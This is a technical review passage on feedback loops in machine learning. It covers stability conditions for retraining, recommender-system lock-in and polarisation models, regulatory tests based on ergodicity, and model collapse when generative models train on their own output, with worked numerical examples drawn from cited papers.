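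If memory only delays users' responses, without adding to them, the original condition does not change. Brown and colleagues study a population of several equal groups, where the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still converges if εβ/γ < 1, but more slowly. They simulated three such groups of loan applicants, using credit records of 18,357 people for each. Retraining every round settled sooner, but retraining every third round, after all groups had caught up, usually needed fewer refits. Waiting for all groups to catch up did little to reduce the advantage of being informed early. In the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group with retraining every round, and 2.09% more with retraining every third round.

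If the response is self-defeating, even a pure delay can lower the limit on η. In the traffic loop with k = −1.5, the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.67 if drivers act on each forecast one round late, and to 0.53 if they act two rounds late.

Waiting for people to settle before each refit can also destabilize the loop. In the habit formula with m = 0.5 and k = −0.6, habit cancels most of the reaction when the platform refits every round. Each refit multiplies the error by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the loop converges almost at once. If the platform instead waits until viewers have fully adjusted, each refit multiplies the error by the long-run response of −1.2, and the predictions diverge. To converge, the delayed schedule also needs partial updates, with η below 0.91.

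### Slow learners and fast populations

Engineers usually deal with a system's memory by making the controller slow relative to the system, which is called timescale separation. This is central to feedback optimisation, in which an optimisation algorithm controls a live system, such as a power grid, using measurements in place of a complete model. *Online Optimization of Dynamical Systems With Deep Learning Perception* (Cothren, Bianchin and Dall'Anese, 2022) assumes that the system has one steady state for each constant input and approaches it exponentially fast. The system therefore stays close to its steady state while the slow controller changes the input. The paper proves that the loop is input-to-state stable with respect to neural network errors and changes in outside disturbances.

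He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, carry this idea over to populations whose data shift in response to decisions. Each person has a state, such as an opinion or preference, that depends on its previous value, the current decision θ(t) and a fixed personal trait. The main condition is contraction: if the decision stays the same, the distance between two possible states of a person with the same trait must shrink by a factor m < 1 each round. Let V(t) be an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the present data and the data that the population would eventually produce under the present decision. In suitably scaled units,

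V(t) ≤ m·V(t−1) + m·L·‖θ(t) − θ(t−1)‖

where L is the long-run sensitivity of people's states to the decision. If m = 0.9, L = 1 and the decision never moves by more than 0.1 per round, V eventually falls to 0.9 or less. Halving the movement halves this limit.

Their algorithm differs from ordinary retraining because each update follows an estimated gradient with two parts. One part takes the current data as given, and the other accounts for how changing the decision will shift the settled data. The second part requires an estimate of the long-run sensitivity, but not a full model of how people change. For a run of T rounds, the step size must be at most a constant divided by √T. The constant is the smaller of two limits, one of which depends on memory and shrinks as m approaches 1. With everything else fixed, that limit is about 8.6 times smaller at m = 0.9 than at m = 0.5.

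Under these conditions, if the loss is also smooth and sampling noise is limited, the average squared gradient of the long-run loss over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T. The average distance between the present data and the settled data falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). The first rate is the same as for stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex problem without feedback. It is still slow, since halving the typical gradient takes 16 times as many rounds.

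The condition does not require a product like εβ/γ to stay below 1, so small steps and anticipation can replace the small-gain condition. However, the theorem guarantees only that the long-run loss becomes nearly flat around the typical decision, which might be far from the best one. The contraction assumption also excludes populations that could settle in more than one way, such as the creators who converge on whichever format started ahead.

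Slow learning has another drawback when the environment drifts. *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Lauand and Dall'Anese, 2026) bounds the squared distance between a controller's decisions and a moving performatively stable point. The bound has separate terms for random noise, measurement error, drift and errors in the constraints. Smaller steps reduce the noise term but increase the drift term, so the best step size is not simply the smallest one. Because the method doesn't anticipate the population's response, it still requires a small-gain-like condition: the sensitivity of the data to the decision times the sensitivity of the gradient to the data must be smaller than a curvature constant.

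### Ergodicity and integral action

In a loop with random behaviour, individual outcomes may fluctuate forever even if the overall totals are steady. A natural requirement is then that each person's long-run average exists and doesn't depend on where the loop started. Mathematicians express this through an invariant measure, a probability distribution over the loop's states that stays the same from one round to the next. If the loop has exactly one invariant measure and approaches it from every starting point, it is uniquely ergodic.

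Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, show that integral action, a common engineering method, can destroy this property. A controller with integral action adds up all past errors and keeps adjusting its signal until the average error is zero. The paper considers an authority that broadcasts such a signal to many agents and observes only their total response. For example, a city might adjust a price to keep pollution at a target, while each hybrid car switches to electric power at random, with a probability that depends on the price.

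A perfect sum of the errors never loses the effect of its initial value. If each agent has finitely many possible actions and all the quantities involved are rational numbers, every error is a whole multiple of some smallest unit, say 0.5. The stored sum then always differs from its initial value by a multiple of 0.5. If two copies of the loop start with sums 0.2 apart, those sums can never become equal, so the loop is not uniquely ergodic. Fioravanti and colleagues prove this for controllers with integral action whenever the probabilities of the agents' actions vary continuously with the signal and the controller receives a moving average of the total.

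Their simulation shows that an offset between two grids can have a large practical effect. Ten agents compete for a resource, and the controller aims to keep five of them active. The first five are active 97% of the time if the signal is high and 2% of the time if it is low. For the other five, the figures are 3% and 98%. Either way, five agents are active on average, so the controller has no error to correct. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the controller met its target on average, but the initial value of its stored sum determined which group received the resource. Replacing the perfect sum with one that retains 99% of its value each round removed the dependence on the starting point but left a small persistent error in the total.

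Under the partial updates described above, the influence of past predictions fades in the same way, since each update keeps only a fraction 1 − η of the old prediction. A platform would have integral action if it kept raising or lowering a ranking weight until total watch time reached a target.

Randomness can also make stability easier to establish. Fioravanti and colleagues use a 1988 theorem for loops that apply one of several maps at random. Under this theorem, such a loop needs to contract only on average, as measured by the logarithm of the change in distance. Suppose that k in the watch-time loop is 1.2 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The loop fails the small-gain test because the test uses the worst case, 1.2. But the product of the two values is 0.72, so the gap between two copies of the loop with the same sequence of k values typically shrinks by about 15% per round, and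 the loop is uniquely ergodic.

### A regulatory test for AI systems

In *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) propose building this requirement into regulation. They adapt two ideas from American civil-rights law, equal treatment and equal impact. Equal treatment concerns a single pass through the loop between an AI system and its users. Equal impact requires that every user's long-run average outcome exists, does not depend on initial conditions, and is the same for everyone, or for everyone in a class defined by attributes that the law does not protect. They note that the proposed EU AI Act already required developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to address biased outputs caused by feedback loops.

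The mathematical test represents the loop as a graph whose arrows show which transitions are possible. If every part of the graph can be reached from every other part, an invariant measure exists. If this can also be done in the same number of steps for every pair of parts, the measure is unique and the loop approaches it. The maps that move the loop between states must also contract. For linear systems, they do if the retrained model and the filter that prepares its data are each stable on their own.

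Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that refits its scorecard every year from 2004 to 2020. They simulated 1,000 households at a time, with incomes drawn from census figures for three racial groups, and average default rates fell towards a similar level in all three. This is weak evidence of equal impact, because the simulation covers under twenty years and counts only defaults on mortgages the lender offered. Households could have similar default rates but very different chances of getting a mortgage.

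A loop can also pass the graph test even though its starting point still affects it over any useful timescale. The earlier school that gave advanced teaching only to groups with a predicted success rate above 1/2 fails the test, because its loop has two separate resting points. If the school refits each year on 30 students, and chance reverses its decision for 5% of them, every prediction can eventually lead to every other. The invariant measure is then unique, so two identical groups have the same long-run average wherever they start. But a group's low prediction rises above 1/2 only if more than 15 of its 30 students receive the teaching by chance in the same year, which has a probability of about one in nine trillion.

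## Do recommender systems behave as the stability conditions predict?

Control theorists have proved results for a few models of recommender systems, and the simplest of these has a single user. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe a reader whose opinion o on one issue lies between −1 and 1. A news aggregator offers the reader one article at a time, with position p = +1 (in favour) or p = −1 (against). Each article moves the opinion:

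o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

The three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They set how much the reader's next opinion depends on their initial opinion, their current opinion and the article. The reader clicks with probability 1/2 + o·p/2, so a reader with opinion 0.6 clicks on 80% of favourable articles and 20% of unfavourable ones.

The aggregator receives only the clicks. It picks a position at random in a fraction 2ε of rounds and otherwise offers the position with the higher click rate so far. Articles influence the reader whether or not the reader clicks, a rule Rossi and colleagues chose so that the reader's bias towards agreeable articles could affect the reader's opinion only through the recommendations.

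### Lock-in

In most simulated runs, one position soon dominates. The opinion then fluctuates around one of two averages:

(α·o(0) ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

The table applies the paper's formulas to a reader who starts at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.7.

| Share of random recommendations | Average opinion if favourable articles dominate | Click rate | Average opinion if unfavourable articles dominate | Click rate |
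|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

With 10% random recommendations, two readers who start with the same opinion can end up on opposite sides. Each aggregator keeps favouring the side it settled on because those articles get the higher click rate. For example, a reader at −0.3 clicks on 65% of unfavourable articles and only 35% of favourable ones, so the aggregator keeps recommending mostly unfavourable articles, even though it would get more clicks in the long run if it had settled on favourable ones.

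Strong initial opinions prevent this. Both outcomes are possible only if the initial opinion is no further from zero than (γ/α)(1 − 2ε). For α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.45, and Rossi and colleagues found that 1,000 simulations for each initial opinion matched it very well. More randomness also weakens the effect but reduces clicks. Raising the share of random recommendations from 10% to 50% cuts the shift in opinion from 0.45 to 0.25, and the table shows the click rates.

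The reader poses no obstacle to a small-gain argument, because a lasting one-unit rise in the average position of the articles eventually raises the opinion by γ/(α + γ), which is 0.5 here. The aggregator's choice, however, jumps from one position to the other when the two click rates cross, so its incremental gain has no finite bound. A small-gain argument therefore cannot show that the first few clicks stop mattering, and in this model their effect is often permanent. It is trivial to certify that opinions stay bounded, because each new opinion is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1.

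### A recommender that accounts for the network

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, add social influence and let the platform recommend any position between −1 and 1. In their main example, user i's next opinion is

x_i(t+1) = (1 − a_i − b_i)·(weighted average of opinions in i's network) + a_i·p_i(t) + b_i·d_i

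where p_i is the recommended position and d_i is a fixed outside influence, such as a prejudice. The recommender maximises expected clicks minus a penalty for polarisation. In the simulations, opinions between −0.5 and 0.5 incur no penalty, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance beyond that range.

The platform again observes only clicks while it operates. It holds every user's recommendation fixed for 60 rounds, so that opinions can nearly settle (the timescale separation described earlier), and records the click rates. A neural network estimates opinions from these rates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy data, estimates how far a change in one user's recommendation moves everyone's opinions. The platform then adjusts the recommendations slightly in the direction that should improve its objective.

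The guarantee depends on two main conditions. First, opinions must approach a unique steady state exponentially fast whenever the recommendations stay constant. The example above meets this condition if every user gives some weight to recommendations or outside influence. Averaging over a network cannot enlarge the largest difference in opinion between two copies of the population, and multiplying by 1 − a_i − b_i then shrinks it.

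Second, the step size η must satisfy

η < 1/(2L′), with L′ = L_p + L²·(L_x + 2)

Here L bounds how far settled opinions move per unit change in the recommendations, while L_p and L_x bound how quickly the slope of the click probability changes with the position and the opinion. The largest permitted step shrinks as opinions respond more strongly to recommendations. If L_p = L_x = 1, for example, raising L from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from about 0.29 to 0.125.

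Under these and some technical conditions, the average squared size of the gradient, which is zero at a stationary point, stays below a bound. The bound never falls to zero because it includes the errors in the estimated opinions, click behaviour and sensitivities. The theorem also doesn't rule out a poor local optimum.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 15 users, each lasting 25,000 rounds. Compared with a version that ignored the network, the full design increased engagement by about 1.3% and reduced the measure of polarisation by about 9.3%. Both versions also attracted more clicks than Rossi and colleagues' recommender, but the comparison favours them because seven of the 15 users preferred articles close to their own opinion and that recommender offers only extreme ones.

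Scaling this up would be difficult. The filter estimates 225 sensitivities for 15 users, and would have to estimate a trillion for a million users. The neural network also needs training data in which users report their actual opinions after receiving the same randomly chosen recommendations for a long time. The simulation used 500 such trials, and running each one on a real platform would mean intervening in people's opinions.

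### Too much weight on engagement

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) study what happens when a platform knows exactly how opinions respond but chooses a bad objective. Their model covers many users and several related topics, and the recommender minimises a total cost over an infinite future. The cost falls when recommendations align with opinions, which stands in for engagement. It includes penalties for polarisation, for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle, for strong recommendations, and for giving neighbouring users very different recommendations.

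For one user and one topic, with the neutral opinion as the natural resting point, the cost at each moment is

q·x² − e·x·u + r·u²

where x is the opinion, u is the recommendation, q combines the penalties on polarisation and deviation, e is the engagement weight and r is the price of strong recommendations. Completing the square turns this into

r·(u − e·x/(2r))² + (q − e²/(4r))·x²

If q > e²/(4r), extreme opinions always cost the platform something, and the best policy stabilises the loop. For the full network, Mariano and Frasca prove the same result with the smallest penalties and the largest engagement weight:

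(smallest deviation weight) + (smallest polarisation weight) > (largest engagement weight)² / (4 × smallest exposure weight)

The exposure weight is their name for the price r. Because the engagement weight enters squared, doubling it requires four times the penalties.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how abruptly the guarantee can disappear. Let the opinion follow dx/dt = −2x + u, so that a neutral recommendation (u = 0) brings it back to neutral, and set e = 6 and r = 1. The threshold for q is 9. At exactly q = 9, the cost is (u − 3x)², and the platform can keep the cost at zero, its minimum, by recommending u = 3x. The opinion then follows dx/dt = x and grows without limit. At q = 9.1, the best policy is about u = 0.95x, and the opinion returns to neutral. Below 9, the policy u = 3x makes the cost fall without limit as the opinion grows, so no best policy exists.

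The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With e = 2, r = 1 and q = 0.9, it fails narrowly, since q would have to exceed 1. The best policy still brings the opinion back to neutral. The unlimited growth is partly an artefact, because opinions in this model have no maximum. On a bounded scale, the user would end up at the extreme.

In a longer version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add a penalty c·(u − x)² on recommendations far from the user's current opinion. In the case of one user and one topic, the condition becomes

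q + c > (e + 2c)² / (4(r + c))

With q = 4 and r = 0.5, the largest safe engagement weight is 2.83 without the new penalty and 3.48 with it at c = 1. This maximum approaches 4.5 as c grows. If q = r, the new penalty has no effect.

The optimal policy generally bases each recommendation on the opinions of everyone in the network. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) avoid this by basing each recommendation only on the opinions of a chosen set of users. They certify the restricted policy with a storage function, which represents stored energy in dissipativity theory and must fall at least as fast as the platform incurs cost. They can also split the test into smaller inequalities for overlapping groups of users. If all of these hold, the whole network is stable, but a stable design may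 fail some of them.

These certificates still require the platform to observe opinions directly and to know who influences whom. They apply to a fixed policy and do not cover the errors of a model that the platform keeps retraining on clicks.

### Interests that run away

Some simulated users have interests that no stable recommender could keep within bounds. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item by a number μ with no upper or lower limit. The user clicks on a displayed item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a fixed step, and not clicking lowers it by the same amount. The step varies from item to item, up to a size of 0.01. For some items it is negative, so a click lowers μ and not clicking raises it.

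In the simulation, the system showed the user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. The user's initial interests were random numbers between −1 and 1. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the five most positively reinforced items. One of these four was given the user's exact interests, and another was given the exact steps. The other two were standard algorithms that learn from clicks while trying out uncertain options. The fifth recommender chose items at random, and interests still drifted, but slowly.

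The user block causes this. For an item with a positive step δ, the average change in interest per display is δ·(e^μ − 1)/(e^μ + 1), which is about δμ/2 when μ is small. Each display therefore multiplies a small interest by about 1 + δ/2. With δ = 0.01, the interest doubles after about 139 displays. The multiplier exceeds 1 whatever the recommender does, because the recommender can affect only how often it shows each item.

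Jiang and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new items combined with continued random exploration. With a fixed catalogue, at least one item must appear infinitely often, but if the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the platform can limit how often it shows any single item. In their tests, random selection and one of the two learning algorithms stopped the runaway even when the catalogue grew more slowly, while the other learning algorithm needed proportional growth. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge never stopped it. A little noise in the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the narrowing, because it helped the system find the items that reinforced themselves fastest.

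Jiang and colleagues also give a condition for stability. If an update always brings any two different interest levels closer together, the interest settles at a unique value. They add that this condition is "almost always impossible to verify" in practice, because nobody knows the update function.

Other early simulations had similar results. According to Mariano and Frasca, Chaney and colleagues (2018) found that repeatedly training a system on data it has influenced can reduce diversity and long-run usefulness. Barlacchi and colleagues describe agent-based models by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues (2020) in which small initial biases grow into large imbalances. In control terms, such growth suggests an incremental gain above 1, at least while the differences are small.

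### Two years of simulated retraining

Barlacchi and colleagues' own simulation, described earlier, is closer to how a platform operates. It starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers buying 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners playing 9,254 artists. The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first four months of data and used the next two months for tuning and testing. They then simulated 24 months, retraining each model every month. In the first year, each retraining used all interactions so far. After that, it used the initial data and the latest twelve months.

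Each time a user chose an item, they picked it from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate. The researchers tried rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% and repeated each setting five times. They measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient of a user's consumption counts, which is 0 if the user has consumed every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 if one item dominates. The same coefficient for total sales or plays measures how concentrated demand is on popular items.

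At the end of the two years, higher adoption generally went with more even individual consumption, weakly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. Collective demand on Amazon became more concentrated. Under the most concentrating model, the collective coefficient was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of items from that model's results, coffee had 36% more purchases at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer. On Last.fm, collective concentration changed much less.

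Individual variety fell over time under every recommender, at every adoption rate and in both datasets. Heavier use of recommendations gave users a more even starting point but did not stop the decline.

The result is weaker evidence against recommenders because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommendations, and because the simulated population has its own feedback loop. Users who choose for themselves choose from options that are mostly past favourites and popular items.

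The measure may also exaggerate the trend, because the individual coefficient is defined over a user's entire history. If a customer buys coffee four times a month and one new item every month, the coefficient rises from 0.30 after the first month to 0.76 after 24 months, even though the customer's behaviour has not changed. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month would avoid this problem.

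A lower coefficient can also be misleading. Barlacchi and colleagues found that under one model, Last.fm users mostly redistributed their attention among artists they already played, even though their listening seemed to become more varied as adoption rose.

### Experiments on real platforms

Field experiments measure how users behave instead of assuming it, and their results conflict. One line of work in Barlacchi and colleagues' review, including a randomised field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2018), finds that recommendations broaden what individuals buy while concentrating total demand. Another, including a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020), finds less variety in what individuals listen to. On politics, the review lists Levy's field experiment on social media (2021) among the evidence that algorithmic exposure can increase polarisation, but other large experiments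 found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes.

The algorithm's role is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues (2015), which found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking algorithm did. This fits a model in which most of the amplification happens in the user block, but it doesn't show that the amplification leads to runaway interests.

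A null result over a few months is compatible with a large effect later. Suppose a feed would eventually shift an opinion by 0.45, as in the first row of the table above, but the opinion covers only 1% of the remaining distance each week. After 12 weeks it has moved by about 0.05, which an experiment could easily miss. A feed with no effect would produce the same null result, so the result provides little evidence for or against a large eventual shift.

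Besides duration, another difficulty is that an ordinary A/B test, which compares a treated group with a control group over the same period, barely reproduces the retraining loop. If 1% of users receive a new ranking and the platform trains a single model on everyone's data, the treated users' reactions barely affect the next model.

In the watch-time example, suppose the platform permanently adds 10 seconds to the predictions it uses for ranking. Before any retraining, average watch time rises by 8 seconds if k = 0.8 and by 11 seconds if k = 1.1, which might be hard to tell apart in an experiment. As the platform retrains on everyone's responses, the increase levels off at 40 seconds if k = 0.8, but if k = 1.1 it grows without limit in the linear model.

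A test of this kind also compares people who use recommendations more with people who use them less at the same date, the comparison that misled observers of the simulated platforms. If both groups are becoming less varied, but the group that uses recommendations more started out more varied, the experiment will seem to show that recommendations increase variety. To detect the decline, researchers would have to follow both groups through many rounds of retraining and compare each with its own past. Barlacchi and colleagues list short observation windows and platform policies among the limits of online experiments.

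### Divergence or a poor fixed point?

Of the models here, Jiang and colleagues' comes closest to literal divergence, since interest in some items grows without bound. The click probability, however, converges to 1. It is already 99.3% at an interest of 5, so a platform that monitored only click rates would see almost no further change and could conclude that the system had settled. Jiang and colleagues note that their results carry over to interests on a bounded scale if one stretches that scale before measuring distance.

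Barlacchi and colleagues report that collective concentration rises more and more slowly, and they interpret this as saturation rather than endless divergence. This is limited evidence for convergence, because a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1 and must level off eventually in any loop. Individual concentration on Amazon was still rising almost linearly after 24 rounds, so the simulation hadn't reached a fixed point by that measure.

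All of these simulated platforms would have qualified for a certificate of boundedness, since shares of consumption always lie between 0 and 100%. An incremental certificate would have been much harder to obtain, because an item that slips from 20th to 21st place on a user's list loses all its recommendations to that user at once, a jump like the one in the schools example. These jumps may average out across many users, but confirming that would require measuring how many items lie close to the cutoff.

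Passing the incremental test would not prevent narrowing either. In the first model, if the reader's initial opinion is 0.3, we can replace the aggregator with one that knows the reader's opinion and recommends articles with an average position 1.5 times as strong, up to the maximum of 1. The reader's long-run gain is 0.5 and the recommender's is 1.5, so the loop gain is 0.75. The small-gain condition holds, and the opinion converges to 0.6 from every starting point of the recommender. The reader reaches the same value when the original aggregator mostly shows favourable articles. The certificate rules out the other outcome, −0.3, but it allows the reader's initial opinion to double.

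A designer who objects to the doubling can set a stricter limit. If the recommender multiplies opinions by g, the final opinion in this example is 0.5/(1 − 0.5g) times the initial one, as long as no recommendation reaches the maximum. To keep the increase below 20%, g must be below about 1.17, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.58. The small-gain calculation can therefore limit this kind of narrowing if the designer chooses an acceptable amount in advance and includes it in the condition.

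For platforms too complicated for such a formula, simulations could at least distinguish lock-in from convergence to a common end state. Barlacchi and colleagues ran each setting five times, but the runs began with the same historical data and differed only by chance. A direct test of whether the first model's influence dies out would start the same simulated population with two different first models and track whether the recommendations in the two runs grow more alike over the 24 rounds.

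## Is model collapse an unstable feedback loop?

Generative models, which produce text or images, can influence their successors more directly than recommender systems do, because developers collect training data from a web that already contains the models' output. Over several generations the models may lose diversity or accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. In the simplest case the loop gain is exactly 1, so errors carry over from one generation to the next without multiplying as they do in the watch-time example with k = 1.1.

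### The founding experiments

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs, and measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain.

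Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any of that text, performed 20 to 28 perplexity points worse. The decline was minor when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every generation's training data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition of this kind was not the whole cause of the decline, since penalising repeated phrases made later models worse.

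Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image generators from scratch, including StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. When each generation trained only on its predecessor's images, cross-hatched artefacts spread over the faces within a few generations, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline. Adding enough new real images in every generation could prevent it.

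Other groups have since avoided collapse in similar loops. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the published results "strikingly inconsistent". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much real data enters the loop, what happens to old data, and how the models generate their output.

### The synthetic fraction as a loop gain

Hardt analyses the case of unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in high-quality real text, given the tokens before it, and let P(t) be the distribution that the current model produces. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest is new real text, the training data follow

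(1 − λ)·P* + λ·P(t)

Language models usually train by minimising cross-entropy, and the best possible fit under this loss reproduces the distribution of the data. Therefore

P(t+1) − P* = λ·(P(t) − P*)

The synthetic fraction λ of the training data is the loop gain, so each round of retraining multiplies the model's error by λ. Real text acts as the stable signal. With 90% synthetic data, the error still falls tenfold in about 22 rounds. At λ = 1, the next model is identical to the current one, so training only on its own output neither improves nor damages it.

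The share of real data need not stay constant. Hardt shows that the error vanishes if the shares from all rounds add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum and permanently leave half of the first model's error, as in the earlier example of house prices.

If actual training adds an error of at most η in every round, the earlier small-gain bound becomes η/(1 − λ), which is 10η with 90% synthetic data and 100η with 99%. At λ = 1 there is no bound, and the total error can grow to η times the number of rounds.

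Fu and colleagues obtain the same sum for a wider class of models. Their bound on the error after i generations includes a term proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)^i)/α

where α is the share of real data, or 1 − λ. This equals 1 + λ + λ² + … with i terms. With 10% real data it never exceeds 10, and as the real share approaches zero it approaches i. The rest of their bound requires a property they call recursive stability, which limits how much the output after many generations can change when one example in the original dataset changes.

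### Sampling noise at a gain of 1

A bell curve is the simplest generative model that shows collapse. If we start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat, the variance tends to shrink. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because this is always slightly smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, the expected variance is 99/100 of the previous value. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

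Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. both use the corrected formula and prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The average logarithm of the factor is about −0.01, so the median variance falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations.

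The mean also wanders, because nothing in the loop pulls it back. Under maximum likelihood, each generation increases the variance of the mean across runs by exactly the amount it removes from the expected variance of the fitted curve. After 100 generations, the variance of the mean is 0.63 and the expected variance of the fitted curve is 0.37. Pooling the output of many independent runs would still recover the original spread, because the runs have come to differ from one another as each has lost variety.

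A loop with gain 1 preserves old errors without enlarging them, while each generation adds new sampling error at a rate set by the sample size. With 10,000 samples per generation, the expected variance takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its initial value. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, even with the corrected variance estimate.

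They also calculate how quickly a simple word-frequency model loses words. A word's expected count stays the same from one generation to the next, but once the count reaches zero, the word never returns. A word that occurs c times in the original text survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). For 100 generations, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that occurs 10 times and over 99.99% for one that occurs 1,000 times. Rare words disappear first, which matches the loss of unlikely events that Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse.

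These are toy models, but they suggest that sampling noise alone acts too slowly to explain the image experiments, where models trained on tens of thousands of images deteriorated within five generations. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Both can push every generation in the same direction. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the cross-hatching in their generated faces comes from the network's architecture. At a gain of 1, an error repeated in every generation grows in proportion to the number of generations, while random errors grow only with its square root.

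### Fresh and fixed real data

Alemohammad and colleagues tested a loop that fits a bell curve in every generation to 100 new real samples and 900 synthetic ones, so λ = 0.9. The loop ended up equally far from the true distribution whether they trained the first model on 100 or 1,000 real samples. The first model's influence had died out, as a gain below 1 implies.

Some error remains because each round brings new sampling noise. Each fit to 1,000 samples adds an error with variance 1/1000 to the mean, and the loop carries over 0.9² = 0.81 of the existing variance. The total settles at about

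(1/1000)/(1 − 0.81) = 1/190

The mean is then as accurate as an estimate from 190 real samples, although only 100 arrive in each round. The synthetic samples help because they carry information from earlier real data. Alemohammad and colleagues also found in simulations that synthetic data seemed always to help when the models sampled from exactly the distribution they had learned. When sampling was biased towards typical outputs, too much synthetic data gave worse results than the fresh real data alone.

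The benefit of fresh real data is less clear for neural networks. In a five-generation test on digits and celebrity faces, *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) found that fresh real images only partly prevented the decline. This is compatible with a gain below 1, which limits recurring errors without removing them.

Fresh data are not strictly necessary for stability. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, consider a developer who reuses the same real dataset in every generation. Let w be the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, so that λ = w/(1 + w). They prove that a model starting close enough to the best fit to the real data returns to it if

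w·(1 + L·ε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, α measures how sharply the training objective curves around that model, and L bounds how much the curvature changes when the data change. The condition therefore requires a good first model and enough real data.

If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and w must be below 1/2, which means less than a third of the data may be synthetic. Hardt's idealised loop converges with any synthetic fraction below 100%, so this condition, like other small-gain tests, rejects many stable loops. The condition also guarantees only that the model returns to the best fit to one dataset. Any flaw in that dataset remains, whereas fresh data would gradually correct it.

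*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) contrasts this theorem with the finding of Alemohammad and colleagues that only fresh data prevented decline. A difference in setup helps reconcile the two results. The theorem applies to a constant share of real data, but in the StyleGAN2 experiment with a fixed set of photographs, the researchers added to a pool of synthetic images in every generation, so the real share kept falling.

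### Replacing or accumulating data

A falling share of real data need not be harmful if the developer keeps all the data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) among the work showing that accumulating synthetic data from all generations can limit the model's decline, even without new real data in each generation.

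In the bell curve example, suppose the pool starts with 100 real samples and each generation adds 100 samples from the latest model without discarding any. The newest batch makes up 1/2 of the pool, then 1/3, then 1/4, so its sampling error shifts the mean less each time. As fractions of a single batch's error variance, the variances of these shifts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which sum to about 0.64. The mean's total error variance therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit. The expected variance of the curve always stays above 99% of its first value, whereas it falls to 37% after 100 generations if each batch replaces the last.

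The loop gain is still 1 in this example, so accumulating data limits new noise but does not correct existing errors. If the original 100 samples were unrepresentative, every later model will have the resulting error.

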